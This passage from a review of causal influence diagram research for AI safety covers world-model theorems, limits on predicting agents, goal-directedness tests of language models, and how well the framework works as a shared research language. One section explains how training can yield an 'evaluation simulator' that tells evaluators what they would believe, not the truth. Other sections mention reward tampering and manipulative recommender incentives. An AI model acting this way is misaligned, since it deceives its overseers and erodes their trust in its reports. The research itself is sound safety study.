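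An invented example shows how the proof works. An agent forecasts whether there will be a traffic jam and scores 1 if it is right. It sees neither the weather nor the road. It rains on 20% of days, and jams occur on 80% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones, so they occur on 40% of all days. Without further information, the agent should forecast no jam.

Suppose someone makes it rain by seeding the clouds and tells the agent. If the agent knows that rain causes jams, it will forecast a jam and be right 80% of the time. An agent that wrongly believed jams cause rain could fit all the ordinary data equally well. But it would expect the artificial rain to leave the chance of a jam at 40%, so it would forecast a clear road and be right only 20% of the time.

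A researcher can recover the exact probabilities by mixing two changes. With probability $q$, someone makes it rain. Otherwise, someone makes it rain and also keeps the road clear. The agent knows $q$ but not which of these has happened. The chance of a jam is $0.8q$, so the agent should switch its forecast to "jam" when $q$ passes 0.625. A researcher who sees only this switch can calculate that the chance of a jam in the rain is $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. The same method works for dry days and ordinary days:

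| With probability $q$ | Otherwise | Agent switches at $q$ | Chance of a jam in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes it rain | Someone makes it rain and keeps the road clear | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Someone keeps it dry | Someone keeps it dry and blocks the road | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Nobody intervenes | Someone blocks the road | 0.833 | 0.4 |

Forcing the weather changes the chance of a jam, so there must be a path from rain to jams. The last row then gives the chance of rain, because the overall chance of a jam is 40% only if the chance of rain is 20%. The researcher has recovered the graph and its probabilities without observing either variable.

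Richens and Everitt prove that this is possible in general under these assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect anything else that affects its utility.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The researcher knows the utility function, and the variables include every common cause.
- The agent knows what has changed and chooses optimally after every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value.

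The agent's decisions then reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility. This holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned cases such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

The first assumption excludes many of the cases that matter most for safety. The grade predictor satisfies it, but the recommender does not, because its posts change opinions that affect clicks. The path test shows that the assumption excludes any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on an ordinary variable. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these cases. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan partly extended it in 2025.

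### Agents that are nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose regret is at most $\delta$ after every change. The researcher can then recover an approximate model. For small $\delta$, the bound on the error in each probability grows in proportion to $\delta$.

In the traffic example, suppose the agent's regret never exceeds 0.1. When someone makes it rain, the agent might switch forecasts anywhere between $q = 0.5625$ and $q = 0.6875$, so the researcher's estimate of the chance of a jam could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. For dry days, it could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.36. These ranges don't overlap, so the researcher can still tell that rain affects jams. If rain had only a slight effect, the ranges would overlap and the researcher could miss the arrow from rain to jams. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated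 simulated environments with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, and showed that it could recover causal models from agents with limited regret.

They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any utility that depends on the same variables. This matters for goal misgeneralisation because what an agent learned while pursuing one goal would be equally useful for pursuing another.

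Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently robust agent must already contain a causal model, which people could extract. This is their reply to critics who doubt that causal methods for safety and fairness are practical when causal models are so hard to obtain. Their extraction procedure requires an agent that copes with changes to every relevant variable. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal graph.

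### World models in agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment's dynamics stay fixed and the goals vary. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

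The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of depth 51. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one at goals of depth 101. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate model of the environment, even if it often fails.

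The method extracts the model by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can jump a gap 70% of the time and will make 50 attempts. It must commit to succeeding either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A perfect agent changes its choice when $k$ is about 35, which reveals the robot's success probability, $35/50 = 0.7$.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

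The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind needs no model of what its actions do, and that nobody could extract one from its policy. The theorem also assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent observes completely. It shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

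It also does not show that the agent knows which variables cause which within a single moment. An agent needs this knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment, but not to achieve new goals in a familiar one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) builds on both results to study robust decisions under uncertainty.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

If an agent has a world model, we might be able to infer it from the agent's past behaviour and then predict what the agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this is possible. They assume the agent chooses what is best according to its own model and is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it.

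Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. It knows exactly how each affects its patients, and it observes their blood pressure. Its developers want to use it for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to a healthy level. Among the original patients, 40% had healthy blood pressure. The share of all patients who had both healthy blood pressure and a good outcome was 20% with treatment A and 40% with treatment B.

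The observations don't reveal what the AI thinks would happen if the drug changed the blood pressure of the other 60%. It might expect none of them to have a good outcome, or all of them:

| | Lowest success rate the AI could expect | Highest success rate the AI could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the AI might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the observations. In one, B succeeds 80% of the time and A 20%. In the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. B's advantage over A in the AI's world model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

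An agent is "weakly predictable" if observers can rule out at least one of its options, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one. Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common. If 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and the share with both healthy blood pressure and a good outcome was 70% with B and 30% with A, the ranges would be 70% to 80% for B and 30% to 40% for A, so we could be sure that the AI would choose B.

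Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact for interventions that fix a variable. If their test can't rule out a decision, that decision is best under some world model that fits the observations, so collecting more data of the same kind won't help. They also show that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. A safety test in one environment may therefore not show what a model will do in another, even if the model is competent and its goal is known.

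Later results relax some of these assumptions, including that the agent pursues the known utility. However, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, these results consider only substitute goals that remain correlated with the real one when conditions change. An agent that had learned a completely different goal would be even harder to predict.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

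These theorems concern competent agents. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully language models use the competence they have. Under the maximum entropy measure, a model that tries hard and fails can look aimless. Everitt and colleagues instead compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

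$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's score on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\pi^*_c}$ is the best score possible with the model's abilities $c$. A result of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

They used text-based tasks with three, four or five blocks:

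| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate tool, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but build the towers step by step despite random errors and distractions |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

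To measure a model's capabilities, the researchers tested each skill separately. For the first task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it judged tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated agent's towers 17 cm, and the model's towers 16 cm, the model would score 0.5 because its improvement over random was half the simulated agent's.

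Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially in gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their small shortfalls were within the margin of error. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

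Many models were fairly good at estimating a height when that was their only task, but took too few measurements when it was one step in a larger task. This violates the optimality assumption. The measurements had value of information and the score didn't penalise taking more, so an optimal agent would have kept measuring. Combining skills may itself be an ability that the models lacked. Everitt and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation of this kind, a general decline in performance on longer inputs, because the shortfall differed from that decline.

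The results may not hold for current models. The newest of the eight models tested is from February 2025, and the researchers excluded models that reason at length before answering because these often made up the environment's responses. The assumption that a model acts optimally could be much more accurate for newer models, even where it was poor for their predecessors in early 2025.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model agent in a grid world. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour, but changes that left the difficulty the same did not. The agent also coped with instrumental goals. The study then used probes, simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information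 about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

Other researchers worry about too much goal-directedness. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests agents that operate computers for "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a task when they shouldn't. A language model judges whether the agent showed an undesired intention and, separately, whether it carried that intention out. The judge infers intentions from the agent's reasoning and actions rather than applying the behavioural test for intention.

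### Why correct feedback can't guarantee honesty

A capable AI system might know things that its developers can't check, so it would be useful to train it to report what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams to show why this is difficult. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the agent considers it the most likely answer. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes a call that is honest but not truthful.

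The paper first proves that an agent's honest answers are the same as its truthful answers if its observations are enough to settle the question and it adapts to changes with low enough regret. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, such an agent has an accurate model of the world, so its best guess is always correct. Developers who could always recognise the truth could therefore reward honesty in this agent by rewarding true answers.

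Developers can't always recognise the truth. Consider an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with an engineer judging its answers. An honest agent reports whether it thinks the code works. An "evaluation simulator" reports what the engineer would think. The paper proves two results about this difference:

- **If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.** For instance, if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, the agent scores best by calling code with that bug correct. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't learn to predict them.
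- **If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.** Both agents give the same answers in training. They differ only when they meet bugs too subtle for the engineer, where the honest agent reports a bug and the simulator says that the code is fine.

The second result follows from the one about goal misgeneralisation, with "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" as the two goals. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, so for all the developers know, it could produce an agent with either goal. It doesn't show that honest agents are impossible, or even unlikely. A real training method might favour honesty, perhaps because honest answers are easier to learn, but the developers couldn't tell from the agent's answers in training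 whether it did.

The paper simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The encouraging result and the one about predictable mistakes are also subject to the limits of Richens and Everitt's theorem, including its restriction to decisions that don't change the environment. The result about perfect feedback doesn't need that restriction, because its proof requires only that a suitable evaluation simulator exists.

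Developers could avoid the impossibility result by using a training method that distinguishes between the two agents. The paper suggests feedback from interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, but doesn't propose a specific method. Such a tool would have to distinguish what the model believes from what it expects the evaluator to believe, and an evaluation simulator has to represent the evaluator's beliefs to answer.

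## Judging whether the framework is a shared language

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues offered causal influence diagrams as "a common language for incentive analysis". If it is a shared language, separate research groups should use the same definitions and prove new results with them, reviewers outside those groups should accept the work, and the definitions should help settle disagreements.

Citations alone are weak evidence that the framework is a shared language, since a paper can mention it as background and then use other methods. A paper uses the framework if it includes a causal influence diagram and bases its argument on it, or if it proves a result about such diagrams.

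### Authors and reviewers

In April 2025, the Causal Incentives website listed 20 papers. Tom Everitt was an author of 18 of them, and Ryan Carey, the group's other founder, was an author of eight. The two without Everitt were *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, which extends causal games to agents that forget, and *Counterfactual Harm*. The research therefore depended heavily on one person. But Everitt was the first author of only four papers, and eleven other people were first authors of the remaining 16.

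A group's list of its own work can't show how many outsiders use the framework. It does show who reviewed the work:

| Where the paper appeared | Field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | AI in general | 5 |
| AAMAS | Systems with several agents | 2 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 2 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 1 |
| UAI | Reasoning under uncertainty | 1 |
| TARK | Rationality and knowledge | 1 |
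| SciPy | Scientific software | 1 |
| *Artificial Intelligence* (journal) | AI in general | 2 |
| *Synthese* (journal) | Philosophy | 1 |
| Workshops and preprints | Various | 4 |

The paper on imperfect recall won a best paper award at TARK in 2023, and Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal world models received an honourable mention at ICLR in 2024. The framework clearly passes outside review, but reviewers judge whether a result is correct, new and interesting, and they can accept a paper without using its definitions themselves.

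Members have continued to publish since then. In 2025, Everitt co-wrote papers on predicting agents and on the goal-directedness of language models. Lewis Hammond and Sebastian Benthall, who both represented the group in 2023, each co-wrote an extension of the framework in 2026. The group has given less attention to its shared resources. PyCID's latest release is from 2023, and the April 2025 list omitted *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which members had published the year before.

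### A result that two groups found

Everitt and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that the graph test for value of information is complete. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved the same result in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim in a separate 2020 paper. Everitt and colleagues describe these as independent discoveries made after their 2019 preprint was online.

This is good evidence that the result is correct and that other researchers found the question worth asking. It is weaker evidence of a shared language, because if those researchers worked independently, they did not get their definitions from the preprint. The result also doesn't require the arrows to represent causes, so it belongs to the older theory of influence diagrams. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives require causal arrows, and the independent proofs don't cover them.

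The two lines of work later came together when Sanghack Lee joined Carey and Robin Evans on their 2024 paper about insoluble diagrams, which starts from Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 test. Carey led the project and devised the proofs, while Lee and Evans actively supervised. Even this joint paper changed the terms, using "scoped graph" for its diagram and "contexts" for an agent's observations.

Cognitive scientists had also drawn influence diagrams with causal arrows before the working group existed. Everitt and colleagues credit Jern and Kemp (2011) and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) with using them to model human decisions, though less formally. Several groups have therefore had the same basic idea and developed their own versions of it.

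### The first users

The 2021 paper cites six works as evidence that the language was already useful. They address problems such as reward tampering and whether people can redirect an agent. Everitt was an author of three, and the others were by Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, and by Holtman.

All of these authors had some connection to the group. Shane Legg was an author of both the Armstrong paper and the 2021 paper. Marcus Hutter wrote the reward tampering paper with Everitt, and the 2021 paper thanks Michael Cohen and Koen Holtman for their feedback. Kasirzadeh and Evans, who used the diagrams to study user tampering in the same year, also thank members of the group. These connections don't count against the framework, since new methods often spread first through personal contact, but they do show that its early users were not very independent.

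By 2024, researchers less closely connected to the framework's developers had shown some interest in it. Carey cites Ashton and Franklin (2022) and Carroll and colleagues (2023), who proposed using instrumental control incentives to describe or measure manipulation, and Sharkey and colleagues (2024), who proposed using incentive concepts in safety audits. But he found only "a handful" of works that had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments.

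### Recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much they engage with the framework. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) cites the 2021 paper but has its own procedure for building influence diagrams, which starts with a causal graph and a description of what someone values. Each variable that contributes value of its own gets a value node, with arrows to that node from the variable and its direct effects. A variable that matters only as a means to something else gets none. The procedure addresses the problem of where to put the utility nodes, which every analyst faces, but the paper is closer to citing the framework than to using it.

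*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains causal influence diagrams and Richens and Everitt's theorem to mathematicians who are new to the subject. It contains no new results about the diagrams, but it could bring in researchers who have no connection to the working group.

*MONA* does use the method. It uses the 2021 paper's path test for instrumental control incentives, unchanged, as a lemma to prove a new theorem about a training method. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also states its problem in causal influence diagrams and proves new results about it.

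The clearest use by outsiders is Liu and colleagues' work on steering several agents by intervening on one of them. They work at universities and institutes in China, the UK and Finland, and none of them was among the group's representatives in 2023. They use multi-agent diagrams to design the intervention and to work out which ways of training the agents should succeed with it, then check the results in experiments. However, the graph test they rely on comes from Koller and Milch's 2003 paper, so their work shows that influence diagrams are useful more than it shows that the newer incentive concepts are.

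Other researchers have extended or avoided the multi-agent part of the framework. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) builds on multi-agent influence diagrams, citing Koller and Milch as well as Hammond and colleagues. It adds a "causal Bayesian game" for cases where the causal structure of the game is uncertain.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use a different formalism to study the effects of agents' strategic decisions. They turn a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure, which maps the states a system can be in and the joint actions that move it between them. Each move corresponds to an intervention on the agents' variables. They remark that little research has been done on causality among strategic agents, two years after Hammond and colleagues published their long paper on it. Researchers on this question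 evidently don't yet have a standard language.

### One name for several things

Even papers that use the framework don't always mean the same thing by its central term:

| Source of the definition | What "causal influence diagram" means |
|---|---|
| Heckerman and Shachter (1994) | An influence diagram that has to represent causes only partially, downstream of the decision |
| Everitt and colleagues (2021) | A graph whose arrows all represent causes, without any probabilities |
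| *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) | A causal graph together with its probabilities and utility functions |

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) is about agents that plan over many steps without seeing the full state of the world. It includes probabilities in its definition of a causal influence diagram and attributes that definition to the 2021 paper, although the 2021 paper uses a separate term, SCIM, for a diagram with functions and probabilities. *Math for AI safety* also includes probabilities in its definition. Hammond and colleagues did so in 2023, so the change began within the working group.

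The difference affects what an incentive test means. The example recommender had three possible sets of click rates. Under the 2021 definition, all three share one diagram, which admits an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. Under the newer definition, each has its own diagram, and one of these lacks the incentive. Someone who read a 2021 theorem with the newer definition in mind could wrongly conclude that the incentive is present in all three.

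Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 definition causes a different problem. In the earlier example where $W$ always copies the decision $D$, the utility might be $W + D$ or $2D$. Carey notes that the definition accepts a diagram with no arrow from $W$ to the utility in either case. An analyst who drew that diagram when the utility was $W + D$ would miss the incentive to control $W$.

Researchers have deliberately changed other definitions. Jørgensen and colleagues remove utility nodes from the graph and make utility a function of the other variables. They argue that an outcome is part of what a utility consists of, not a cause of it. For example, if a group's utility is defined as the sum of its members' utilities, nobody can change the sum without changing some member's utility. A graph with separate nodes for these utilities would treat a logical relationship as a causal one. Their change is reasonable,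 but it would require restating the path test, which looks for a path to a utility node.

Benthall and Lujan keep the utility nodes but let earlier variables restrict which decisions are available, as a bank balance limits spending. They also allow inputs with no specified probabilities. Their models include a familiar kind of diagram as a special case, so other users of the framework can easily follow the extension.

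The vocabulary for games is less consistent. Hammond and colleagues distinguished causal games from other multi-agent influence diagrams, but Liu and colleagues treat all such diagrams as causal. Benthall and Lujan credit Koller and Milch with first combining game theory and Pearl's account of causation, although the arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams need not be causal. Hammond and colleagues also used "pre-policy" for interventions that agents know about, while Liu and colleagues use it for the rule that sends a signal to the agent being guided.

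Most of these papers state their definitions, so a careful reader can translate between them, but a theorem from one paper doesn't automatically apply to a diagram from another. The framework only partly meets the first requirement of a shared language, because its users draw similar diagrams and rely on the same ideas about paths but don't use the same definitions.

### Disagreements that it has settled

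Exact definitions have exposed several mistakes. In 1999, Nielsen and Jensen proposed testing whether an observation is useful by checking whether it still gives information about utility once all the agent's observations are known. Everitt and colleagues point out that, read literally, "all the agent's observations" includes the one being tested. In the grade predictor, the test would therefore reject the applicant's school, the only useful input. The later definition excludes the tested observation.

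The dispute over the chess program's incentives also ended in agreement, when researchers who had objected to the 2019 definition joined its proponents to write the 2021 paper. Kenton and colleagues later used mechanised graphs to find a path missing from the diagram of the redesigned recommender. In each case, researchers could point to a particular arrow or condition and show what followed from changing it.

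These successes mostly involved people who already accepted the framework. Paul Christiano's actor-critic example came from outside, and the group's answer was incomplete because the group had no incentive test that covered both agents together.

Some disagreements are about which concept matters, such as whether a definition of incentive should include side effects. The definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* does. Causal diagrams can show exactly where that definition differs from an instrumental control incentive, but not which of the two a regulator or designer ought to prevent.

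### Carey's assessment

Carey, the framework's co-founder, is also one of its most useful critics. In his thesis, he writes that the framework has succeeded in clarifying safety problems but has so far only partly succeeded when applied to safe AI design.

He thinks the knowledge required may explain why so few experiments have used incentive concepts. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, for example, designers need either the recommender's own causal model of manipulation or a forecast of how users' preferences would change without it. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. A safer objective may also make the system perform worse, which gives developers less reason to try it.

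Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent has learned a causal model, but Carey gives several reasons why this may not solve the problem. Real systems can't adapt to every change, so they may lack parts of the model. What they have learned may be spread across millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. The theorem also guarantees only a model of interventions. Response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives all involve comparing what happens in two incompatible worlds, and an agent may be unable to make such comparisons reliably.

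This matters less for the graph tests, which can rule out an incentive without calculating any of these quantities. But to know how strong an incentive is, designers will need either further assumptions about independence or new definitions that are easier to test. Carey also suggests studying whether advanced systems contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with programs that play chess and Othello.

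Some safety problems aren't mainly about incentives. Carey gives the example of getting an AI system to explain its decisions. An analysis of response incentives could identify which observations affect the decisions, but the system might still be unable to explain its decisions, even if it would benefit from doing so.

### Do the variables mean the same thing to an AI?

A more philosophical objection is that a causal diagram depends on how someone divides up the world. One critic imagines a sprinkler that should run only when a violet cube is on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube painted with a fine mixture of red and blue. It looks violet to the owner but not to the sprinkler's sensor, so the grass dies. People may agree on what "violet cube" means because they have similar eyes and brains, but an AI system might divide the world differently.

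Defenders reply that each variable needs a definite procedure for measuring and setting it. Once people have specified those procedures, anyone who carries out the same experiment should get the same distribution of results. The owner and the sensor are measuring different variables. This problem isn't unique to causal models, since natural language has it too. On this view, the diagrams are mainly a way for people to describe AI systems precisely to each other.

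This is a good defence of the diagrams as a language for researchers. It is less convincing for methods that depend on the agent's own model of the world, such as the test for intention. If a recommender has no internal concept that corresponds to "the user's opinions", researchers may not be able to tell whether it intends to change them. Defenders accept that such differences between an agent's concepts and ours could become a serious problem with superintelligent systems.

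### Description and design

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) makes a more practical criticism. Su calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph and derives what an agent has reason to do. Su instead wants to build incentives into personal AI agents that work for the same person long-term. An agent that performs well might receive more computing power, memory or authority, much as a good employee earns a raise or a promotion.

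Su's criticism is valid for the theorems but not for everything built on them. Path-specific objectives and MONA both change what an agent is trained to do, and the diagrams help explain which incentives those changes remove. Still, neither approach gives a company a complete way to manage an agent after deployment.

The two approaches also overlap more than Su's contrast suggests. For Su, an incentive must affect the agent's options or payoff, since otherwise it can't change the agent's behaviour. A causal diagram could express much of this, especially in Benthall and Lujan's version, where earlier variables can restrict a decision. Su knew of the framework but based the theory on principal–agent models from economics, which study how one party can motivate another whose effort is hidden. So the causal framework was not the natural language for at least one researcher working directly on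 AI incentives.

Su tested these ideas in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. Describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources given to the agent raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The improvement doesn't establish that the models responded to an incentive, because extra resources could improve their answers whether or not they did.

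### Why other researchers could join in

The founder of a theory of agents can easily remain the only person working on it if newcomers have to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics before they can contribute. Newcomers to the causal incentives framework had less to learn because its founders took d-separation and structural causal models from Pearl, and influence diagrams from decision analysis. Researchers in causal inference and decision analysis already knew much of what they needed.

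The work also divides into problems small enough for a doctoral student to finish and publish. One paper can prove that a graph test is complete, and another can extend the test to several decisions or apply it to fairness. Carey's thesis consists largely of three such papers. According to FHI, the group included researchers from Oxford and Toronto from early on, which gave the work a base outside DeepMind.

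The Causal Incentives group has also made it easier to start using the framework. It provides PyCID for analysing diagrams and a package for drawing them, and it invites others to join its meetings. In a 2023 introduction to their research, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues said they hoped to motivate others to help build a formal theory of safe AI.

The familiar mathematics makes a common language harder to establish. Researchers who know Pearl's work or Koller and Milch's can build what they need directly from those sources, as Liu and colleagues largely did. They can choose their own names and definitions without agreeing on them with the working group.
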